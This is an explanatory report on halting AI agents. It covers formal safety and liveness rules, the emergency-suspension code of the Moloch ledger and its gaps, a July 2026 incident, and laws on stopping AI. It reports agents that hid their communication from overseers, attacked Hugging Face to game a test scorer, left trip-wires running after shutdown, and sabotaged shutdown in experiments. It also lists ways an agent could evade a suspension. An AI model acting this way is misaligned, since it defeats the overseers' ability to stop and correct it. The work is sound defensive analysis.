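# Emergency suspension of AI agents: enforcing a halt across nodes, global pauses and recorded resolution

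## What an emergency suspension has to achieve

An emergency suspension is an order for an AI agent, or every agent in a system, to stop acting immediately. An agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it act through tools, accounts and other programs. That software makes stopping difficult. A user can end a conversation with a chatbot by closing the window, but an agent may have payments queued on another machine, hold passwords to outside services, or have passed half of its task to other agents. *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, an article in Homeland Security Newswire, argues that a convincing instruction to stop achieves little if the model can keep using its tools. It recommends a "stand-down drill" before an agent gets access to any system. The organisation orders the agent to stop, then checks that it has lost all access and ceased all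 activity. The drill has to include agents working as a team.

Suppose a company has an agent that pays supplier invoices. For each payment, the agent writes a short record, signs it with a cryptographic key that only this agent holds, and submits the signed record, called an event, to a log that the company keeps on three servers, A, B and C. Each server is a node, a machine that accepts or refuses events or actions on behalf of the system. A principal is a person or organisation with authority over the agent, in this case the finance director. Assume that the bank pays only when a node has accepted the matching event, so that refusing the event also stops the payment, although many real systems lack this link.

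At ten o'clock the finance director notices that the agent has paid the same invoice four times. She signs a declaration, the record that opens an emergency and orders a halt. Servers A and B receive it within a second, but server C is behind a failed network link and receives it four minutes later. In that time the agent submits a fifth payment to C, which accepts it because the halt has not arrived. The next day she learns that the supplier's system had been sending duplicates. She gets the fault fixed, lifts the suspension and writes a resolution, the record that closes the emergency and explains how it ended. If nobody writes a resolution, the agent may still be suspended six months later, or a colleague may have quietly switched it back on, and an auditor who reads the log cannot find out why.

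Three requirements cover what went wrong, or could have:

1. The suspension rule: while an agent is suspended, no node accepts a new event from it.
2. The pause rule: while a global pause is in force, no node accepts an event from any agent except those that the order names as exceptions.
3. The resolution rule: every declared emergency eventually reaches a recorded resolution.

A suspension can be partial. The finance director could stop the agent from making payments but still let it read invoices, or block it from one supplier's account. The suspension rule then applies only to events the order covers.

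### Two kinds of requirement

Computer scientists call a requirement that something bad never happens a safety property, and a requirement that something good eventually happens a liveness property. Leslie Lamport described the two informally in 1977. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave liveness a formal definition, which shows precisely why the resolution rule differs from the other rules.

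They treat one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, $\sigma = s_0 s_1 s_2 \ldots$, in which each single action leads from one state to the next. (If the program halts, its last state repeats forever.) A property is a set of such runs, and a program has the property if all of its possible runs belong to the set. Write $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of a run. A property $P$ is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at some definite point, after which no continuation $\beta$ can repair the damage:

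$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\; \forall \beta : \; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

A property is a liveness property if no finite beginning $\alpha$ is ever beyond repair, so that some continuation always satisfies it:

$$\forall \alpha \;\; \exists \beta : \; \alpha\beta \in P$$

The suspension rule fits the safety definition. The bad thing is a node accepting an event from a suspended agent, which happens at one identifiable moment. Even if the company later recovers the money, the run is still outside the set. The pause rule fits the definition too. There, the bad thing is a node accepting an event from an agent that the order does not name as an exception.

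The resolution rule is what Alpern and Schneider call a leads-to property, in which any event of one type is eventually followed by an event of another. Here, a declaration has to lead to a resolution. If the finance director's emergency has been open for 400 days, nobody has broken the rule, because she could still write the resolution on day 401. For the same reason, nobody can ever prove a violation from a finite log. Alpern and Schneider also require that the second event be satisfiable, which here means that somebody must always be able to write the resolution. If the only person with the right to sign it has left the company and taken her key with her, the emergency can never close.

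Their paper is about proving programs correct, not enforcing rules on a running system, but the difference seems to carry over. Proving a safety property means showing that every step preserves some condition. A node can enforce the suspension rule in much the same way, by checking each event as it arrives and refusing any that would break the rule. Proving a liveness property requires what Alpern and Schneider call a well-foundedness argument, which roughly means finding a quantity that falls as the program runs and cannot fall forever. No such quantity falls while an emergency waits for the finance director to return from holiday. Refusing events cannot produce a resolution, because somebody has to find out what happened and write it down. A deadline would let a node detect that the record is missing, though not write it, because "No emergency stays open for more than thirty days" is a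 safety property that is breached at a definite point, the end of the thirtieth day.

A system can always satisfy the safety properties by refusing more events, but this also blocks honest agents. A crashed node, for example, satisfies both the suspension rule and the pause rule because it accepts nothing. The example also leaves open when the suspension rule starts to apply. If it applies from the moment of the declaration, server C broke it at some point before four minutes past ten, and could have kept it only by refusing events as soon as it lost contact with the others. If it applies from the moment each node learns of the declaration, C did nothing wrong, but the money is still gone. Under that weaker reading, a node that never hears of the halt never breaks the rule, so the rule is of little use without a further requirement that the declaration reach every node. That requirement is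 again a leads-to property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and "stop this agent" is an ordinary demand that contains both.

### Moloch

Moloch, the running example below, is one of the few projects that write down such requirements in a form an outsider can check line by line. It is an open-source audit ledger, a log designed so that nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. Daemoniorum LLC wrote it in the programming language Rust. Moloch groups signed events into blocks and provides Merkle proofs, short calculations that let anyone confirm an event is in a block without reading the whole block.

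Moloch's code for halting agents is in *emergency.rs*, a source file of about 1,300 lines that opens with the question "How do we stop this?" It defines seven emergency actions. A principal can suspend an agent, permanently revoke its credentials, end a session, withdraw one capability, block a resource, pause all agents except specified ones, or order a rollback of an agent's actions since a given time. The file also defines records for declarations and resolutions, and a registry of suspensions that a node checks before it accepts an event.

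The developers say that the code follows the Agent Accountability Specification, which has numbered requirements. The emergency module cites two of them. The comment beside INV-EMERG-1 reads "Events from suspended agents MUST be rejected". INV-EMERG-3 labels the check for a global pause, during which, according to another comment, only exception agents can act. The specification's own wording may differ from these comments, and searches for the file, AGENT_ACCOUNTABILITY.md, found no public copy. The numbering implies an INV-EMERG-2, but the module never mentions it, and its requirement is unknown. The module also defines a resolution record but doesn't require anyone to write one.

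Moloch is young software, and its published core library is at version 0.1.0. The developers count about 48,700 lines of Rust in 16 packages, with 870 tests, and they keep a roadmap of known gaps. Searches found no documented use of it outside the project. The emergency module contains no code that stops a running program, although the README advertises "kill switch controls for immediate agent shutdown". Its registry returns yes or no when a node queries it about an agent, and everything else depends on the node making that query. The tests at the end of the file cover the emergency actions and the records but not the registry, which enforces INV-EMERG-1 and INV-EMERG-3, though tests elsewhere in the project may cover it. Moloch is therefore useful here as a precise statement of what a halt should do, but it supplies no evidence about how halts go in practice.

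### The July 2026 incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran internal cybersecurity tests on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that was responsible for most of the behaviour described here. OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards to measure what the models could do, but it meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents found an unsanctioned way to exchange messages, and between 8 and 13 July they sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share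 AI models and data. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read this material and warn that it made errors, so the figures are best taken as approximate. They did not examine how OpenAI responded, so the account of the halts relies on what OpenAI said.

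According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the first clear occasion for a halt came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after agent activity had knocked out an internal service, OpenAI took that service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them during this period. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that an internal team had seen an agent using a message board in late May,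 but that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not see the significance of this.

The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. The company detected the intrusion, closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, says that the company still did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July. Hugging Face therefore had to defend itself without authority over the agents and without knowing who had it. Its measures may not fully explain why the attack declined. Wijk and colleagues found that activity against the company had already dropped sharply by the morning of 12 July, because many agent runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators they identified, and because the attack was producing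 nothing useful against the scorer.

The agents also tried to halt each other with signals such as HOLD and STOP, which they developed to keep out of one another's way. OpenAI quotes a complaint that another group "ignored our pause requests". One agent that doubted whether it had permission to act against Hugging Face paused until another agent wrote GO and gave it a six-minute deadline. These signals were only requests, and no machine blocked the actions of an agent that ignored them.

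OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, after a security alert led it to the agents' activity, and on 20 July it blocked the test from running at all. By 23 July staff reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family, which had been running with little traffic and had been identified only after the 23 July report. A well-resourced company, working on its own machines with its leadership involved, took ten days to get from the first stop to the last one that it knows of. The suspension rule depends on a complete list of what to suspend, and OpenAI's list was incomplete.

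Stopping an agent also did not always end its effects. Wijk and colleagues describe automated "trip-wires" that sent information to the message board after the agent that set them had stopped running. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents from a different model found key material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access.

There is good reason to expect fewer such emergencies from the agents that companies deploy. OpenAI notes that the tests ran without its products' safeguards, and that in a later evaluation the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This evidence has less bearing on how well a halt works once someone needs one, because the late checkpoint and the leftover keys were failures of inventory and revocation, which can also occur in deployed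 systems.

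## Declaring an emergency: who may do it, on what evidence, and what is recorded

A halt begins when a person or a program classifies a warning as serious enough to act on. Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff, but on-call staff advised letting the test run continue. Stopping the run would have required someone with the authority to order it, and later reviewers would have needed a record of the order and the reasons for it.

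### What a declaration contains

A declaration in Moloch has seven fields. The action is the order, such as suspending an agent, and the initiator is the principal who gives it. The priority, one of four levels, sets how quickly somebody should respond. The evidence field lists the logged events that prompted the order. The other three fields record the time of the declaration, the time by which the initiator expects to resolve the emergency, and the principals to notify.

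Only the action and the initiator are compulsory. The code sets a missing priority to High and a missing time to the current time. The evidence field can stay empty. This makes sense in an emergency, because looking up event numbers for half a minute could let another payment go through. But it also means an auditor may have nothing to check in a valid declaration except a sentence of free text.

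The evidence field accepts only event identifiers. A supplier's phone call has no identifier, so someone has to log it as an event before a declaration can cite it. The initiator can enter the time of the order by hand. This is useful when a manager orders a halt by phone and a colleague types it up later, but it also lets a dishonest initiator backdate an order.

Each of the seven possible actions needs different information, along with a reason in free text:

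| Action | What the order names | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend an agent | The agent's public key, and whether the suspension covers everything, certain capabilities or certain resources | A set time, or until somebody lifts it |
| Revoke an agent's credentials | The agent's public key | Permanently |
| Terminate a session | One session, a bounded stretch of an agent's work | Permanently |
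| Revoke a capability | One capability | Permanently |
| Block a resource | The resource and the agents barred from it | A set time, or indefinitely |
| Pause all agents | The agents exempt from the pause | A set time, which is compulsory |
| Roll back actions | The agent and the time from which to undo its actions | Permanently |

Moloch also has a function that reports whether an order affects a given agent. It always returns "no" for orders that end a session or revoke a capability, because those orders don't name an agent. A company that used this function to decide which owners to notify would miss the owners of agents affected by those orders.

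### Triggers and response times

Moloch defines seven kinds of trigger and recommends a priority for each. In the table below, an attestation is a signed statement that vouches for an agent.

| Trigger | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent exceeds its rate limit | Less than 5 times the limit | From 5 times | From 10 times |
| Agent attempts unauthorised actions | Fewer than 5 attempts | From 5 attempts | From 10 attempts |
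| Detector reports an anomaly | Score below 0.7 | From 0.7 | From 0.9 |
| Attestation has expired or is no longer valid | | Always | |
| Agent acts outside its session | | Always | |
| Person reports a problem | | Always | |
| Outside source warns of a threat | | | Always |

The expected response time is ten seconds for Critical, one minute for High, five minutes for Medium and one hour for Low. The developers give no reasons for these numbers, and no trigger has Low as its recommended level. An anomaly score of 0.9 is hard to interpret without knowing which detector produced it, and the only explanation in the code is that a higher score is more anomalous. It is also odd that a warning from an outside threat feed always ranks above a report from a finance director who can see four identical payments on her screen.

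Suppose the invoice agent from the earlier example has a limit of 20 payments an hour, and one afternoon it starts paying much faster than usual. Its 21st payment since 14:00 puts it slightly over the limit, so the recommended priority is Medium. At 14:40 it makes its 100th payment, which is 80 too many and five times the limit, and the recommendation rises to High.

Nothing in Moloch's emergency module turns this recommendation into a declaration. The company has to write a monitoring program that does so, or have the program alert a person. If the program may act alone, it could fill in the record like this:

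- **Action:** suspend the invoice agent fully, with no end date, because "100 payments since 14:00, limit 20"
- **Initiator:** the principal on whose behalf the monitoring program acts
- **Priority:** High
- **Evidence:** the identifiers of the 80 payments over the limit
- **Declared at:** 14:40:03
- **Expected resolution:** 17:00
- **Notify:** the finance director and the head of IT

The declaration becomes overdue a minute later, at 14:41:03, even if every server stopped accepting the agent's events within two seconds, because the function that tests for lateness uses only the clock and the priority. The declaration also has no field for the trigger. The monitoring program wrote the payment count into the reason, but if it hadn't, an auditor couldn't tell whether a rate limit, an anomaly detector or a person had started the emergency.

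The finance director's original problem, four payments of one invoice, would not have tripped this rate limit, so somebody had to notice that they were duplicates. Other failures build up through steps that each look reasonable. In *The Law of Stop*, discussed below, the legal scholar Oren Perez cites a 2026 study, *SafetyDrift*, in which a monitor for such patterns detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. A company could feed such a monitor's output into Moloch as an anomaly score, but would have to choose its own scale.

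### One signature or several

Moloch's declaration names one initiator and has no field for a second signature. Whether one person or program should be able to halt an agent alone depends on whether failing to order a necessary halt is worse than ordering an unnecessary one.

People can fail to order a halt even when anyone may do so. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, compares AI agents with escalators, chemical plants and railways. In February 2026 an escalator at a station near Boston trapped a man by his clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Even trained people hesitate. Airlines require pilots to abandon an unstable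 landing approach, but pilots do so only about 3% of the time, according to figures Perez cites.

False halts also do damage. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after a rider had died. With AI agents, an attacker could trigger the halt deliberately, for example to stop a bank's fraud-detection agents instead of trying to evade them.

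A simple calculation shows how additional signatures trade one risk for the other. Suppose that $n$ people can sign a halt and that a node requires $k$ signatures. If each person independently signs in time with probability $p$, the halt goes through with probability

$$P = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

Suppose three people each have a 90% chance of responding in time, and a thief has a 1% chance of holding any one person's key. If a halt requires one signature, a genuine halt fails 0.1% of the time and a forgery is possible 3% of the time. With two required signatures, a genuine halt fails 2.8% of the time and a forgery is possible 0.03% of the time. Requiring all three reduces the chance of a forgery to one in a million, but more than a quarter of genuine halts fail.

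These inputs are invented, and real signers are rarely independent. Three colleagues in the same office sleep at the same hours and may all open the same phishing email. If each of the three has only a 20% chance of answering within the ten seconds that Moloch allows for a Critical emergency, the chance of getting at least one signature in time is about 50%, and the chance of getting at least two is about 10%, so a response that fast realistically needs a machine.

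Automatic detectors also raise false alarms. A company that runs 1,000 agents and scores each one once a minute makes 1.44 million checks a day. If its detector wrongly returns a score of 0.9 or higher once in 10,000 checks, automatic suspension would halt honest agents 144 times a day, and staff would probably soon switch it off.

Older industries often separate raising the alarm from ordering the stop. California's refinery rules, which Perez describes, let any employee recommend a shutdown, while the qualified operator in charge of the unit can order one. On railways, a passenger can raise an alarm, and drivers and controllers then validate it. Refineries have good reason to separate the two roles, because an abrupt stop can cause an explosion. Suspending an invoice agent for ten minutes is far less dangerous, so a single signature seems enough for a short suspension that is easy to lift.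 A second signature makes more sense for extending the suspension, permanently revoking the agent's credentials or pausing every agent.

This arrangement is weakest when the second signer doesn't answer. If the suspension then expires, a faulty agent starts paying again because the signer was unavailable. If it continues until somebody decides, one malicious signer can keep a useful agent suspended for much longer. Continuing the suspension is probably better for the invoice agent, since late payments are easier to repair than stolen ones. A hospital might prefer to let the suspension expire for an agent that orders blood supplies.

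### Checking that the order is genuine

Requiring more signatures achieves nothing if a node doesn't check them. Perez recounts a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study by Natalie Shapira and colleagues. An agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges on instructions from a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

A node that receives a declaration should check at least three things before it acts:

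1. **The signature.** The initiator's key must have produced it, and it must cover every field. Otherwise an attacker could intercept a genuine order and change which agent it suspends, or add an exception to a global pause.
2. **The authority.** A valid signature shows whose key signed the order, but not whether that person may give it. The node needs a list of which principals can order which actions against which agents. The finance director might be allowed to suspend the invoice agent but not to pause every agent in the company.
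3. **The freshness.** An attacker could save a genuine order and send it again after the finance director has lifted the suspension. If every declaration contains a unique number and the node remembers the numbers it has seen, it can reject the copy.

The list of principals also needs protection. If an attacker steals the finance director's key, the company has to remove that key from every node, and a node that misses the update will keep accepting halts forged with it. The company should also keep the agents' keys off the list, or one agent could suspend another that got in its way.

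Perez argues that the checks and the means of enforcing a halt should be independent of the agent being stopped. The agent should not judge whether a valid order binds it. One reason comes from an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above a user's messages, made most models more likely to resist. The trials were artificial, and Perez notes that nobody knows how often models resist shutdown in practice. Still, the results are a good reason to send the order to a node as well as to the agent.

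Moloch's emergency module performs none of these checks. The declaration has no signature field, and the code doesn't check whether the initiator is allowed to order a halt. Other parts of the project may do some of this checking, since Moloch signs its events. But the function that adds a suspension to the registry takes neither a declaration nor an initiator as input. Any program that can call it can suspend an agent, so the checks have to happen before the call.

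### How often anyone stops a harmful system

*The Law of Stop* also contains what Perez believes is the first legal study of how AI incidents end. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, and set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his coding rules. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then coded the other 1,400, each without seeing the other's answers. For each incident, they recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled their disagreements using his own judgement and rules he had registered before applying them. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

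In 972 of the 1,213 cases, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Private decisions, such as a developer withdrawing its product, were the most common reason for a stop, with 76 cases. Government agencies stopped the system in 58 cases, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. A technical cutoff inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, stopped it in only 32.

Perez then asked why nobody had stopped the 972. In 340 cases, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible only in principle, which he attributes to missing legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and missing technology in 126. Among these 632 cases, authority was missing in 92% of those involving economic harm, 90% of those involving societal harm and 83% of those involving informational harm, but only 20% of those involving physical harm. For systems that acted over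 several steps with little supervision, the figure was 14%.

This last figure is the most relevant to AI agents, but it rests on only 35 incidents that involved an autonomous system and a missing stop. Technology was the gap in 30 of them, of which 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and 6 involved software agents. These incidents suggest that self-driving cars have often lacked a way to stop in time, but the study can't establish much about agents that pay invoices or write code.

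The finding that most gaps are legal also depends heavily on one classification rule, as Perez acknowledges. The rule classifies deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as a legal gap by default, because Perez considers the main problem to be the lack of a duty to remove such content. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If those 249 counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to about 41%.

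The 80% figure for incidents without a stop is more robust, because Perez decided close calls against his own thesis and the figure is 82.6% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically. But the models agreed on what stopped the system in only 80% of cases, and when Perez re-examined 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed, he changed 5. The distinction between a stop and no stop is also sometimes hard to follow. A shopping mall docked its security robots within days of one hitting a child, which counts as no stop because the harm was already complete, yet Uber's suspension of self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian counts as a stop.

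More importantly, a database of harms leaves out most of the halts that worked, because a company that suspends an agent before it does any damage usually has nothing to report. The study therefore shows that people rarely interrupted the system in cases where the harm was serious enough to be reported, not that four out of five dangerous systems go unstopped.

### Who may order a halt by law

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or to make stopping possible: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese regulations, two Korean acts and Vietnam's law on AI. Several of the forty are not yet in force. Perez left out laws on particular activities, such as driving, so there are more legal duties to stop an AI system than the survey found.

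Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that a human overseer can interrupt them with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring them to a safe state. The high-risk category would probably not include an invoice agent. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, assigns the overseer. The article sets no standard of evidence for pressing the button, and no public authority can use it.

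Article 26(5) also requires a deployer to suspend its use of a system, and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk. In practice, the deployer decides for itself whether there is a risk, using instructions that the provider wrote. A national authority can require a provider to withdraw or recall a dangerous system, but the law allows up to 15 working days for this. Korea gives officials a more direct power. The head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or health, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because no dedicated institution supports it.

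The United States has no comparable law, but its government has already caused a halt. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export-control order requiring Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government cited a method of bypassing the models' safeguards but published neither the order nor a specific national-security finding. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access returned only on 1 July. A finance director would face a similar problem if they wanted to block one supplier's account but could only turn off the whole agent.

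The U.S. Congress bill *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would create an explicit power. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. According to Perez, developers would have to be able to take four measures:

- stop inference, meaning the running of a trained model to produce outputs
- terminate access to the system
- suspend an identified pattern of use
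- shut the system down

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such measures after a "covered incident". TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that the term includes a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force while the request was pending. The bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for lifting it.

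Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill would apply to few systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a system's training must have cost more than $100 million in computing, and a company offering the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. The Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, began inside a test and mainly involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

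Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, criticises the proposal in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against an intrusion, and that companies would do the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. The bill's timetable supports his first point, because a company would have 15 days to report an incident, and an order could arrive too late to stop an attack that lasts three days. His second point is harder to assess until such a law exists. Both objections are weak against the duty to maintain the ability to stop, because a company could use that ability on its own authority within minutes.

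A national power would also leave most everyday halts to private contracts. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT should halt an agent that is part of a company's software. In the invoice example, the finance director can act only if the vendor has given her a way to halt the agent, and the vendor may not know that anything is wrong. The vendor and the customer need to agree on who can halt the agent before an emergency occurs.

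IT Brew also mentions a Senate bill, announced in September 2026, that proposes an "emergency button". MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Oregon's governor ordered new safeguards for the state's AI purchases the same month, including consideration of a kill switch for certain systems. H.R. 9917 was still with the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu hopes to pass it before newly elected members take office on 3 January 2027. Otherwise, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

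## Refusing a suspended agent's events

A declaration has no effect until some machine acts on it. The agent could read the order and stop, but the shutdown experiments described above give reason to doubt that it always would. Even a cooperative agent may not read the order for several minutes because it is waiting for a slow tool, or it may be running in three copies when only one gets the message. It may also be following somebody else's instructions. In a white paper on agent security, Docker, which sells software for running programs in isolation, warns that a model cannot reliably tell its principal's instructions from instructions hidden in the material it reads. For example, a fraudulent invoice could include a line telling the agent to ignore any order to stop.

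A node can refuse a suspended agent's events regardless of what the agent wants or understands, because it only has to check who signed each event and whether that signer is suspended. Telling the agent about the halt is still useful, because it can then save its work and avoid repeatedly resubmitting the same payment.

### The check, step by step

The test that a node applies before it accepts an event is called an admission check. In Moloch, the main check is a function named `check_agent`, which searches a registry that lists suspensions under each agent's public key. In simplified form, it works like this:

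```
check_agent(agent, now):
    if a global pause is in force and agent is not an exception:
        refuse
    for each suspension listed under agent:
        if it has not expired at time now and it covers everything:
            refuse
    accept
```

Suppose the finance director suspends the invoice agent at 10:00. The table shows what this function does with a later payment under three different orders.

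| Suspension from 10:00 | Event submitted | Result of `check_agent` |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, no end date | Payment at 10:05 | Refused |
| Writing only, no end date | Payment at 10:05 | Accepted |
| Everything, for one hour | Payment at 11:00 | Accepted |

In the first case, the function finds a full suspension that has not expired and returns an error with the reason for the halt.

The second result is surprising because this company treats payments as writing, the one capability the order suspends. The function finds the suspension but skips it because it is only partial. A separate function, `check_capability`, would refuse the payment, but only if the node calls it and specifies which capability the event uses. A third function, `check_resource`, does the same for a particular file or account. A comment inside `check_agent` refers developers to a function called `permits()` for partial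 suspensions, but the file contains no such function. A developer who calls only the general check would enforce full suspensions but not partial ones.

In the third case the suspension ends at 11:00, whether or not anybody has fixed the fault. Moloch measures durations in milliseconds, so a colleague who enters 3600, meaning an hour in seconds, suspends the agent for only 3.6 seconds. The function also accepts a duration of zero, which creates a suspension that expires immediately.

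A node therefore needs all three functions, because neither of the two narrower ones checks for a global pause.

The result of a suspension check depends on what the node passes to it. Moloch has a module that turns agents' actions into events and attaches references to the capabilities involved. If the agent chooses the reference and nobody compares it with the action, an agent barred from writing could label a payment as reading. If the node uses the timestamp the agent wrote on the event instead of its own clock, an agent under a one-hour suspension could date its event two hours ahead and pass.

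An error in the node's own clock can also end a suspension early. Moloch has a clean-up function that deletes expired suspensions. If the clock jumps forward by two days and the clean-up runs, it deletes a one-day suspension that has barely started, and correcting the clock doesn't restore it.

Even a node that runs the right check can break the suspension rule if it records a new suspension after checking an event but before adding the event to the log. To prevent this, the node has to check and accept the event as a single step that no other change can interrupt. Moloch's registry can't guarantee that by itself, because another part of the program accepts the event.

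### Lifting, revoking and restarting

The function that lifts a suspension takes only the agent's key and deletes everything listed under that key. Suppose the finance director suspends the invoice agent from writing because of the duplicate payments. An hour later, the security team suspends it fully because they suspect someone has stolen its key. When the finance director's problem turns out to be harmless, she lifts her suspension, which also deletes the security team's without warning either side.

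The registry's entries don't record which declaration ordered each suspension. Adding the declaration's identifier to each entry would let the finance director lift only the suspension she had ordered. It would also let an auditor match suspensions to orders without comparing free text.

Permanent revocation is supposed to be stronger than suspension, but the registry has no function for adding one. It has functions for adding suspensions and global pauses, but not for the other five emergency actions, though other modules may handle some of those, such as ending a session. To make `check_agent` refuse a revoked agent, a developer would have to enter the revocation as a full suspension with no end date. Lifting any minor suspension of the same agent would then undo the revocation.

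The registry also identifies an agent only by its key. If the invoice agent has a second key, or hands work to a helper agent that signs with its own, the finance director has to suspend each key separately. Her list of keys can be incomplete, as OpenAI's list of checkpoints was.

A restart creates a larger gap, because the registry exists only in the node's memory. A new registry starts empty, so it allows every agent to act. Moloch's file includes code to save a declaration to disk, but not the registry's entries. A node that crashes at 10:30 and restarts a minute later would therefore lose a suspension from 10:00 unless some other program restored it. An agent that can crash the node, for example by flooding it with requests, may be able to lift its own suspension.

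The natural remedy is to rebuild the registry from the log, provided that the company stores its declarations there. This takes some care:

- The node has to enter each suspension with its original start time. If it uses the time of the restart, a one-hour suspension begins again.
- It has to know which suspensions somebody has already lifted. None of Moloch's seven emergency actions is "lift a suspension", so the node would have to infer this from the resolution, if there is one.
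- It must not apply today's suspensions to old events. The invoice agent's payments from March were valid when a node accepted them, and a node that now rejects them can't reproduce the ledger.
- It should refuse events until the rebuild is finished. This blocks honest agents for a while, but otherwise a suspended agent has a short period in which to act.

Moloch's documentation lists events, blocks, Merkle data and search indexes in its storage layer, but doesn't mention suspensions. New nodes can start from a snapshot, a compressed copy of the ledger, instead of replaying every block. The documented contents of a snapshot don't include a list of suspensions either, but they do include the blocks, which a developer could search for open emergencies. The documentation doesn't specify whether Moloch does this.

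### Whether Moloch's nodes run the check

A comment above the registry says that nodes "MUST check this registry before accepting events from agents", but whether they do is unconfirmed. The overview of Moloch's API layer, which receives outside requests, lists storage, an index and consensus as its server's shared state and doesn't mention the registry. The introduction to Moloch's verification package gives valid signatures and unique identifiers as examples of what must be true of every event, but doesn't mention suspensions. Both texts are summaries, so the check could be deeper in the code.

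Moloch's integration tests, which check that its modules work together, don't show whether nodes refuse a suspended agent's events. The test that covers emergencies creates a declaration suspending an agent for an hour, confirms that the declaration names that agent, and writes a resolution with an analysis of what went wrong. It would pass even if every node ignored every suspension, because it never adds the suspension to the registry and the suspended agent never tries to submit anything.

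A more useful test would start a node, suspend an agent, submit an event signed by that agent and confirm that the node refuses it. It would then restart the node and submit another event from the agent to confirm that the node still refuses it. This would take a developer perhaps an afternoon, and any company should run it before relying on Moloch for halts.

### Refusing a record and preventing an act

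Even if the nodes call the registry and never lose the record of a suspension, the invoice agent may still be able to pay. The comments in Moloch's event module contrast events with financial transactions and define events as "immutable records of something that happened". By that definition, the payment comes before the event, so a node that refuses the event keeps the payment out of the log after the money has already been sent.

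The invoice example assumed a link between the log and the bank. Without that link, the agent can send a payment straight to the bank and never write an event.

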